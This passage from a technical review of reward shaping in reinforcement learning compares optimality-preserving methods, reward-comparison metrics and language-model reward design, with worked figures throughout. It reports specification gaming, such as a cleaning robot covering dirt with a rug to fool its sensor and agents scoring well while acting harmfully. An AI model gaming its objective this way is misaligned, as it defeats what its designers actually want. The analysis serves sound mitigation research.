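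Both methods require episodes that end and bonuses that do not depend on actions the agent takes after earning them. In two small test environments, a grid with a locked door and a walk along a cliff, the methods kept the agent from settling on a worse policy and sometimes sped up training.

### Correcting a bonus with separate value estimates

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) drops the requirement that bonuses cancel. Its method, ADOPS, lets the bonus favour some actions over others, as long as it doesn't change which actions are optimal under the task reward. To check this, the agent needs separate value estimates for the task and the bonus. These are the same component values that a trainer would use for diagnosis.

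Write V for the value of a state under the current policy and Q for the value of one action there. The method calculates

gap = (V_task + V_bonus) − (Q_task + Q_bonus)

and then adds a correction to the bonus:

- If the action is worse than the current policy on the task, the correction is the smaller of 0 and gap − ε, where ε is a tiny positive number.
- Otherwise, the correction is the larger of 0 and gap.

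Suppose a state is worth 10 on the task and 4 in bonuses, and one action in that state is worth 9 on the task and 7 in bonuses. The action is worse for the task, but its total of 16 exceeds the state's 14 by 2. The correction therefore takes slightly more than 2 points off the action's bonus, which brings its total just below 14. If two actions have the same task value, the method does not reduce the larger bonus, so an agent that has never found any task reward can keep exploring.

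The proof assumes that the value estimates are accurate and that training doesn't settle on a policy that changing one action in one state would improve. Because the estimates are poor early in training, a variant called ADOPES starts with no correction and phases it in.

### The test on Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which an agent must complete long sequences of moves to score. Forbes and colleagues used it in 2025 to compare the safe methods with random network distillation, a plain exploration bonus. This bonus gives larger rewards for screens that a predictive network has not yet learned to recognise. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two methods were equally good.

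| Method | Game score compared with the plain bonus | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| PBIM | Never scored | 1 per version |
| GRM with a one-step delay | Lower (p = 0.009 with average subtracted, 0.031 without) | 10 per version |
| PIES | Lower (p = 0.059) | 20 |
| ADOPS | Higher on average | 20 |
| ADOPES | Higher (p = 0.038) | 20 |

None of the earlier safe methods beat the plain bonus. The growing repayment stopped PBIM from learning, and GRM did worse as its delay got longer. PIES did well at first, but its score fell rapidly as the bonus approached zero halfway through training and never recovered. This version of PIES shrank the bonus itself instead of keeping a separate advice value, so the result is evidence more about fading bonuses in general than about the original design.

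The early success of PIES probably came from its smaller bonus, since halving the starting bonus in ADOPES also made the agent learn faster. The evidence that ADOPES is better than the plain bonus is modest. It comes from one game, and the result would not be statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of comparisons. The failures of the older methods are more informative, because they show that preserving the best policy does little for an agent that is far from finding it.

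### HEPO: keeping up with the shaped policy

Lee, Hong and Agrawal (2025), in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint*, argue that designers add shaping to get a better policy, so a training method should aim for that directly. Their method, heuristic-enhanced policy optimization or HEPO, trains two policies at once. The reference policy learns from the shaping reward alone, which they call the heuristic reward. The main policy learns from both rewards and solves

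maximise J(π) + H(π), subject to J(π) ≥ J(π_H)

where J is the task return, H is the shaping return, π is the main policy and π_H is the reference. A multiplier, α, turns the constraint into an adjustable weight. Each round of training has four steps:

1. Each policy collects half of the episodes.
2. The algorithm estimates each action's advantage, once for the task reward and once for the shaping reward.
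3. The main policy trains on (1 + α) times the task reward plus the shaping reward, and the reference trains on the shaping reward. Both learn from all the episodes, with a correction for actions that the other policy chose.
4. The algorithm compares the two task returns. It raises α if the main policy is behind and lowers it, though never below zero, if the main policy is ahead.

Suppose α is 1, the main policy has a task return of 40, the reference has 50 and the step size is 0.05. The shortfall of 10 raises α by 0.5, so the weight on the task reward goes from 2 to 2.5. If the main policy later reaches 60, α falls by the same amount. Logging α is useful because a steady rise means that the main policy keeps falling short of the reference.

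The floor protects the task reward only to the extent that the reference policy performs well on the task. If the shaping is so poor that the reference fails, the main policy meets the constraint easily, α falls to zero, and the agent trains on the plain sum of the two rewards, which shaping can dominate.

### Results on robot tasks

Lee and colleagues tested HEPO on 9 simulated robot tasks from IsaacGym and 20 tasks in which two robot hands manipulate objects. The task reward was distance or speed for the moving robots and, in most other tasks, 1 for success and 0 for failure. They used the shaping reward that the benchmark's designers had tuned by hand. They ran each method five times per task.

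HEPO had a 62% chance of beating an agent trained on the hand-tuned reward alone, with a confidence interval that stayed above 50%. It had roughly a 38% chance of failing to do better, so the constraint is a target for training and doesn't guarantee the outcome of a run. A fixed sum of task and shaping rewards did slightly worse than the hand-tuned reward. Agents trained on the task reward alone generally did worse still.

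In Lee and colleagues' experiments, potential-based shaping did no better than the task reward alone. They used the shaping reward as the score of each state, so the agent was rewarded for changes in the shaping reward rather than for its value. This can make the guidance much less useful without changing the best policy, so the result doesn't support their conclusion that the invariance guarantee rarely holds in practice.

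They also asked twelve graduate students with varying experience of machine learning and robotics to write rewards for a robot arm that opens a cabinet. Half the students developed their rewards using HEPO and half using PPO, which HEPO builds on. The researchers then trained agents with both methods on all twelve rewards. Averaged over the middle half of the runs, HEPO scored 0.94 and PPO scored 0.44, where 0 is a random policy and 1 is the result from the original hand-tuned reward. HEPO was significantly better on 9 of the 12 rewards.

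Some of the students' rewards had badly chosen weights. One gave the penalty for large actions a weight of 1, where the original used 7.5. Two had the wrong sign on the distance term, which rewarded the arm for moving away from the cabinet. HEPO's advantage is large, but it trained on both the task reward and the student's reward, while PPO trained only on the student's. The reported comparison doesn't include training on a plain sum of the two rewards, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the constraint and how much from including the task reward. It also covers only one task.

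There is no proof that HEPO converges to the best policy. HEPO also keeps two policies in memory, which Lee and colleagues acknowledge may be impractical for large language models.

### EIPO and the choice of reference

HEPO builds on extrinsic-intrinsic policy optimization (EIPO), which *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, 2022) introduced for exploration bonuses. These bonuses help in some games and distract the agent in others. An agent with a bonus did far better than one with only the game's own reward in Montezuma's Revenge, but far worse in James Bond. EIPO matched the better agent in both games, and the researchers report consistent gains across 61 Atari games.

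EIPO requires the main policy to earn as much task reward as the best policy trained on the task reward alone. That policy isn't known in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward at the same time and uses it as a substitute. If the second policy became optimal, any main policy that met the constraint would be optimal too. In practice, the constraint only requires the main policy to match the task reward that the second policy has reached so far.

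EIPO's constraint requires a policy to match an agent trained on the task reward alone, which may not be a high bar on robot tasks. Suppose that agent succeeds 5% of the time and one trained on shaping succeeds 70% of the time. EIPO's constraint would then require a 5% success rate, while HEPO's would require 70%. In a game like James Bond, where the extra reward does harm, EIPO's constraint would be the stricter one. Training both agents briefly first would show which is the better reference.

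Lee and colleagues tested this choice on standard walking and manipulation tasks. HEPO performed notably worse when its reference policy was trained on the task reward alone, and sometimes did worse than a policy trained only on the shaping rewards. They also replaced HEPO's joint data collection with EIPO's method, in which only one policy collects episodes at a time. With this change, performance fell midway through training and never caught up with standard HEPO.

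### Multipliers in other settings

A constraint can also hold the agent to a fixed standard. In *ConTrack*, Liang et al. (2026) train a policy to track hand motions, with task success as the requirement, and optimise the style of the movement subject to it. They note that a designer who uses fixed weights may have to retune the balance for each recorded clip, or even for different phases of one clip.

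In language-model training, GRPO adds up the rewards before rescaling the sum. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that, as a result, changing one multiplier changes the effective weight of every term. Suppose the task reward and a cost are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1. Raising the cost's multiplier from 1 to 3 raises its effective weight from 0.71 to 0.95 but cuts the task's from 0.71 to 0.32. The remedy, like GDPO's, is to scale each term separately before applying the multipliers, which keeps the task's weight at 1 and triples the cost's.

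### Tuning the weights against the task measure

A search program can also choose the reward weights. It trains an agent with one set of weights, scores the agent on the task measure and uses the score to choose the next set. In 2024 *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape* did this for Lunar Lander with continuous controls, using landing time as the task measure. The search could change the weights on distance, speed, tilt and leg contact, but not the final ±100. It could also change the learning algorithm's settings, such as the learning rate and γ. To save time, it gave many candidates short training runs and continued training only the promising ones.

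The table shows median landing times for two learning algorithms, where lower is better.

| What the search could change | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 273 | 208 |
| Reward weights | 287 | 175 |
| Algorithm settings | 265 | 194 |
| Both | 234 | 177 |

Tuning the reward weights helped SAC but not PPO. When the search also penalised inconsistent landing times, tuning only the weights brought PPO down to 223. The best distance weight depended strongly on the algorithm's settings, which is a reason to tune the weights and settings together.

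The best weight for tilt was usually near zero, but MacGlashan and colleagues found that the tilt term kept a large share of the influence in their trained landers. The two studies used different measures and training set-ups, but together they suggest that a term can affect an agent's actions even if the agent doesn't need it to land quickly.

Each search took about 4 hours for PPO, equivalent to 133 full training runs, and about 60 hours for SAC, equivalent to 80. The result also depends on the task measure. If it includes only landing time, the search doesn't penalize weights that waste fuel. In his review, Bahrpeyma found no method that both tunes shaping by measured return and preserves the best policy exactly, though he sees no theoretical conflict between the two. A designer could do both by letting the search adjust only the scores in an exact potential-based term.

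### Penalising known exploits in a cleaning gridworld

Sometimes the agent has no access to the task reward during training, so it can't compare task returns. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, studies a small example in which a robot on a 5-by-5 grid should carry four pieces of dirt to a bin, one at a time. Its reward comes from a sensor that counts cells without visible dirt, so covering dirt with a rug earns the same reward as picking it up. An agent trained on the sensor reward covered two pieces and delivered none.

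Osei's remedy charges the robot 2 points each time it covers dirt and 2 points if it is still carrying dirt when the episode ends. Counting each of these events as one unit of cost, the totals for an episode satisfy

dirt removed from the sensor's view = dirt delivered + cost

because the robot must have covered, delivered or kept every piece that disappeared. If the designer stopped the robot after K such events, deliveries could never fall more than K below the sensor's count. Osei proves this but doesn't test it. The experiment uses a fixed penalty, which carries no such guarantee. *MC-CPO* (2026), on tutoring software, makes the same point about fixed penalties: if the main reward is large enough, exploiting it can remain the best policy.

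With the penalty, the robot covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces of dirt. The reported cost was 1, so it must have picked up a third piece and kept it, although Osei describes the final policy as free of abandoned dirt. Discounting may be part of the reason, because with γ at 0.95, a 2-point penalty 14 steps away is worth less than the 1 point for picking up dirt. The network's input also doesn't include the time, so the robot can't tell when the penalty is due.

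The improvement came from both the penalty and 20 demonstration episodes, which supplied half of each training batch. In an earlier version, new experience overwrote the demonstrations, and performance fell back towards that of the original agent. The test used a single fixed layout, and the penalty covers only exploits the designer already knew about.

### Which method to use

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | When to choose it |
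|---|---|---|---|
| PIES | A schedule that leaves enough training after the shaping ends | The best policy is unchanged once shaping reaches zero | The agent can manage without shaping after a good start |
| PBIM or GRM | Episodes that end, and bonuses that don't depend on later actions | The best policy is unchanged | Episodes are short |
| ADOPS or ADOPES | Accurate separate values for task and bonus | The best policy is unchanged, if training settles on a stable policy | Episodes are long and the agent needs bonuses throughout |
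| EIPO | A second policy trained on the task reward | No firm guarantee; aims to match the best task-only policy | The task reward alone already teaches a fair policy |
| HEPO | A second policy trained on shaping | No firm guarantee; aims to match the shaping-only policy | Shaping works much better than the task reward alone |
| Automatic tuning | A sound task measure and dozens of training runs | Nothing beyond the measured score | Simulation is cheap and the weights are uncertain |
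| Penalty for known exploits | A way to detect each exploit | Nothing with a fixed penalty; a bound with a hard cap in Osei's grid | The agent can't observe the task reward in training |

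## What this implies for writing a reward function

Most of these training methods work only if the code can calculate the task reward without the shaping terms. Keeping the task reward, the shaping terms and the task measure separate also helps a designer work out why an agent behaves badly. If a trained car often crashes, the crash rate alone doesn't show whether the problem is in the training or the reward. The designer can find out by comparing the reward a safe drive would have earned with the reward for the drives the car makes. If the safe drive would have earned more, the problem is in the training; otherwise, it is in the reward.

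In *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2023) reviewed 19 publications that use reinforcement learning for driving and judged that 13 clearly included shaping. They studied ten in detail, including eight of those 13. None of the eight separated the shaping from the task reward or discussed whether the shaping was safe. Only two acknowledged using shaping, and only three reported the reward their policies earned.

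The environment can return the task terms by name. The training program should add the shaping, because an exact potential-based term has to use the learner's γ and its rule for when an episode ends. A separate function can calculate the task measure from finished runs. If the total return rises while the task return stays flat, the agent is probably getting better only at collecting the shaping.

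### Shaping terms that state real wishes

Separating shaping terms from the task reward is harder when a term serves both purposes. A penalty for jerky control may help a robot learn, but it may also protect the motors and the people nearby. If the designer labels it as shaping and fades it out, the motors and people lose that protection.

The classifications by Knox and colleagues show how much judgement it takes to decide whether a reward term is shaping. They count a penalty for turning the steering wheel as shaping, but they count another reward as free of shaping even though it subtracts 0.1 points for every step with acceleration, to encourage smoothness. A bonus for keeping to the right-hand lane could be shaping or part of the task reward, because some US states require drivers to keep right unless they are passing.

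Even progress towards the destination is hard to classify. If cars earn reward in proportion to the distance they cover, a car that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest, although Knox and colleagues would prefer the second car for their own commutes.

Sutton and Barto, among others, recommend rewarding results rather than ways of achieving them. To test a term, designers can ask whether they would still want it if the agent had already mastered the task. A skilled lander should still come down on the pad, so the distance term reflects something the designer wants, but few people would care whether the lander approached the pad at a steady rate.

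Because the designer chooses which reward terms define the task and which only guide learning, the choice is worth writing down. If smooth driving matters for its own sake, it belongs in both the task reward and the task measure. The designer then has to state how much delay is acceptable to avoid one hard brake. If the penalty for hard braking stays among the shaping terms, its weight may reflect only what made training work.

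### Eight checks for a driving reward

Knox and colleagues propose eight sanity checks. Failing any of the first five means the reward has a fault, while failing one of the last three is a warning.

| Check | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | Does a term reward a way of driving, with no argument that this is safe? |
| Preference order | Do people and the reward rank two drives differently? |
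| Risk tolerance | How many crashes would the reward accept? |
| Loopholes | Does a bad habit of the trained agent earn extra reward? |
| Missing attributes | Does the reward leave out a result that people care about? |
| Redundant attributes | Do two terms count the same result? |
| Trial and error | Did the designer adjust the reward until the agent did well? |
| Incomplete description | Is the reward, discount factor, ending rule or time step missing from the publication? |

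For the second check, they compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well for half its route and then crashes. Seven of the nine rewards they could test scored the crashing car higher. One was the reward for CARLA, a driving simulator. It adds 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of added speed, and subtracts 2 points for moving fully into the other lane but only 0.00002 for total collision damage. On a 1-kilometre route without discounting, a car that crashes halfway at 60 km/h scores 500 + 3 − 2 = 501 points, a parked car scores 0, and one that arrives scores 1,003.

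CARLA's progress term rewards the change in a score, so the total progress reward for an episode depends on the final score. If a designer treated the term as shaping and removed that score from the total, every drive would earn the same 1,000 points for progress, and the car would have no reason to arrive. The progress term is therefore part of the task reward. To make parking better than crashing, the designer needs a collision penalty of more than 501 points.

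The third check finds the crash rate at which driving and staying parked are equally good. One reward, for crossing intersections, has no shaping at all. It gives −0.01 per step, −10 for a collision and +1 for arriving. Staying parked until time runs out scores −1, a successful trip 0.8 and a crash −10.1. If p is the chance of success, the two choices are equal when

0.8p − 10.1(1 − p) = −1

which gives p = 0.835. This reward therefore favours driving even if the car crashes on almost one trip in six. None of the nine rewards required safer driving than the researchers' estimate for a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, although one of the nine was for a racing game. Removing the shaping does not make a task reward correct.

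A large collision penalty can teach a car to stand still, as it did the walking robots. Knox and colleagues therefore suggest fixing the penalty in the task reward at a realistic level, then using a lower weight early in training as temporary shaping. The designer can then judge every stage of training against the same task reward.

To check for a loophole, the designer can take a run that contains a bad habit, edit out the habit and compare the two returns. If the original has the higher return, the reward encourages the habit. One of the ten teams had noticed this problem in its racing car, which did not follow the best line because the reward kept it near the middle of the track.

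### Rewards tuned to one learner

Eight teams told Knox and colleagues how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted the terms or weights by trial and error until the agent did well. Booth and colleagues measured one risk of this practice, that a reward may suit only the algorithm and settings used to tune it.

Researchers trained Q-learning agents on 5,196 reward functions in a grid with food and water. They ranked the functions by the task measure, the number of steps the agents spent without hunger. The ranking at γ = 0.99 had a correlation of only 0.07 with the ranking at γ = 0.8, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Changing the learning rate gave a correlation of 0.11. For a set of 107 reward functions, the correlations between rankings from different algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25.

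One reward gave 0.1 points when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Over 400,000 training steps, agents with γ = 0.8 spent about 94,000 steps without hunger, while agents with γ = 0.99 spent about 13,000. These counts cover all of training, so they reflect how fast the agents learned as well as how good their final policies were.

Booth and colleagues also asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for this task. All but one added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the task reward alone. Just over half submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for at least one placement of the food and water. Most had judged how good each state seemed, and few had considered how reward would add up over a run.

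The researchers then tested for overfitting in 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layouts. Fifteen of them had tried, but not submitted, a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms.

Designers can reasonably tune a shaping term to one algorithm if they keep it separate from the task reward. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error for such shaping because it is part of the training method. But if the tuned sum of task and shaping rewards also defines the task, a comparison of algorithms favours the one the designer used for tuning. Researchers can avoid this by scoring every algorithm on the task measure and spending the same effort on tuning the shaping for each.

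### Comparing two rewards without training

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, introduced a way to compare rewards without training an agent, called EPIC distance. Its first step removes any potential-based shaping by replacing each reward R(s, a, s′) with

R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where S, A and S′ are states and an action drawn independently at random, and E is the average over them. Suppose the designer adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to R. The first term in the brackets then contributes −γΦ(s′), and the second contributes +Φ(s), so both parts of the shaping cancel. The constants that remain cancel with the third term.

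The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards over a sample of transitions, which are moves from one state to the next:

distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 for rewards that differ only in scale and potential-based shaping, about 0.71 for unrelated rewards, and 1 for opposite ones.

A designer who has kept the task reward separate can measure the distance between it and the full reward. An exact potential-based term adds nothing to this distance, so a value above zero points to shaping that could change the best policy. The distance can therefore detect a missing γ, but not a score left over at the end of an episode, because the theory behind it assumes that runs never end.

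The distance also depends on which transitions are sampled. Suppose that, after the first step, the task reward is 100 points on rare transitions and 0 elsewhere, and the remaining shaping is unrelated to it and has a standard deviation of 1. The distance is about 0.15 if one sampled transition in 1,000 earns the 100 points, and about 0.38 if one in 10,000 does. Gleave and colleagues found similar results across the sampling methods they tried, but a designer with a very sparse task reward should try several methods.

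They also proved that a small distance limits how much return an agent loses by following the best policy for the other reward. The loss is at most

16K × (size of the reward) × distance / (1 − γ)

where K is larger when the sample covers the two best policies' transitions poorly. With K and the reward size at 1 and γ at 0.99, a distance of 0.01 still allows a loss of 16 points. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance of this type can guarantee a small loss relative to the gap between the best and worst possible returns. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out a further weakness. The random draws can include impossible transitions, for which a learned reward model may give meaningless values.

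### Comparing a reward with people's preferences

EPIC needs a trusted reward to compare against, so it can't reveal a fault in the task reward itself. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, uses people's preferences instead. A person compares pairs of runs, and the coefficient measures how often the reward puts them in the same order:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

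P is the number of pairs on which the person's ranking and the reward's ranking agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The coefficient ranges from −1 to 1.

Suppose a reward gives 10 points for a safe drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that crashes on 10% of its trips has an expected return of 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. A person would probably prefer to stay parked. The four options (a safe drive, staying parked, a crash and this policy) make six pairs. The person and the reward agree on five, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The coefficient weights the one disagreement the same as any other pair, even though it concerns an unsafe car.

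Exact potential-based shaping does not affect the coefficient if the runs in each pair have the same distribution of starting states, because the shaping then adds the same amount to both on average. The proof assumes infinitely long runs. In short clips, the potential left over at the cut-off can change how a pair is ranked.

In a test of the coefficient, 11 practitioners had to choose the better of two reward functions for the food-and-water task. They could see a ranking of 12 runs that stood in for an expert's preferences. With only the reward functions and this ranking, they chose the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time. Adding the coefficient raised this to 93%, and adding a chart as well raised it to 95%. They also reported a lower mental workload. However, the ranking came from the task measure itself, so the coefficient was unusually reliable in this test.

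Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient on a harder problem in their lander study. Five practitioners tuned the weights without it and averaged 20% success. Six others could see the coefficient, calculated from an expert's judgements of pairs of video clips, and their agents landed on the pad 63% of the time on average (standard error 18 percentage points). Both groups could see the return of every run, so the difference came from having a single score to improve.

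Tuning was still slow, averaging 44 weight changes with the coefficient and 50 without it. The researchers therefore developed Soft-TAC, a smooth version of the coefficient that programs can use to learn a reward from preferences. Neither EPIC nor the coefficient predicts whether an agent can learn from a reward, so a reward that only gives a bonus for landing could score perfectly on both.

### Letting a language model revise the reward

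A language model can do much of the trial and error. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang et al., 2023) gave GPT-4 a task description and the environment's code and asked it to write a reward function that returned each term by name. In each of five rounds, GPT-4 wrote 16 candidates and a program trained an agent on each. The program kept the candidate with the best task score and sent GPT-4 a summary of how that score and every reward term had changed during training, which GPT-4 used to revise the reward.

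The final rewards matched or beat human-written ones on 24 of 29 simulated robot tasks. Ma and colleagues gave the model the separate terms because a task score alone doesn't show why a reward works. But the size of a term doesn't reliably show how much it affects decisions, so component values or influence might be more useful to the model.

Language models can also write reward terms that sound sensible but distract the agent from the task. *Causal Reward World Models* (Yang, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which two robot hands had to open a pair of scissors. The agent held the scissors slightly open to collect a reward for openness and never finished opening them. To identify such terms, the researchers trained agents with many different reward weights and estimated which terms affected task success. They then used the estimates to guide the language model on new tasks.

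In October 2026, *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) introduced BIRD, a benchmark that runs competing methods of this kind under matched conditions. Its researchers tested 30 design choices on nine tasks, and only four clearly helped:

- summarising the feedback before giving it to the language model;
- scoring each candidate by task success;
- showing the model the last four turns of its history;
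- keeping the version of each policy that earned the most under its own reward.

Feedback on each reward term was not among them, which weakens the case that logging terms separately leads to better rewards, at least when the log shows only their size. Scoring by task completion succeeded, which supports keeping a separate task measure.

Feedback of any kind mattered less than expected. On seven of ten tasks, writing all 16 candidates in one round worked about as well as spreading them over several rounds. On the other three, which included some of the hardest, the single round did worst.

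BIRD also measured EPIC distances to each benchmark's reference reward, which the benchmark's designers supply. On the ten manipulation tasks, the distances did not shrink over five rounds and had almost no relation to task scores. A reward can therefore train a good policy without closely resembling the reference.

A good score doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour either. Two of the researchers watched 67 trained policies for a simulated humanoid that had to walk or crawl. Nine policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the researchers judged all nine unnatural. Nearly all the humanoid policies looked unnatural regardless of score, so this isn't evidence that optimising for the score made the movement worse. But hand-written policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned similar rewards, which shows that such behaviour can score well under the reference reward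 itself.

In another task, a robot arm scored well on the reference reward for scratching a patient's itch, even though at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. A limit on force is part of what the patient wants here, although it may look like guidance about how to do the task. If the task measure doesn't include that limit, a search for better rewards won't account for it.

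### A record to publish with a trained agent

Knox and colleagues studied ten driving publications in detail, and only one fully described its reward, discount factor, rules for ending an episode and time step. All four affect what the agent learns. For example, with a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 10 seconds away keeps 37% of its value if a step lasts 0.1 seconds and 61% if it lasts 0.2 seconds.

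A designer could publish the following record with a trained agent. The right-hand column uses the standard lander as an example and lists the results the designer would fill in.

| Item | Entry for a lander |
|---|---|
| Task reward | +100 for coming to rest, −100 for crashing or leaving the screen |
| Costs | 0.30 points per step of main-engine fire, 0.03 for a side engine |
| Shaping terms | Changes in distance, speed, tilt and leg contact; no γ in the formula; final score not cancelled |
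| Wishes stated only through shaping | Landing on the pad |
| Task measure | Share of runs that end at rest on the pad, fuel used, and number of test runs |
| Training set-up | Algorithm, γ, time step, 1,000-step limit, and whether the learner treats the limit as an ending |
| Design history | Number of rewards tried, and the score used to choose between them |
| Returns | Task reward, costs and shaping, each reported separately |
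| Dominance | Share of decisions that change when the shaping is left out, or its influence if actions are continuous |
| Test for harm | Task measure after fading out the shaping, compared with equally long training that keeps it |
| Unwanted behaviour | Anything seen on video that scores well but that the designer would not accept |
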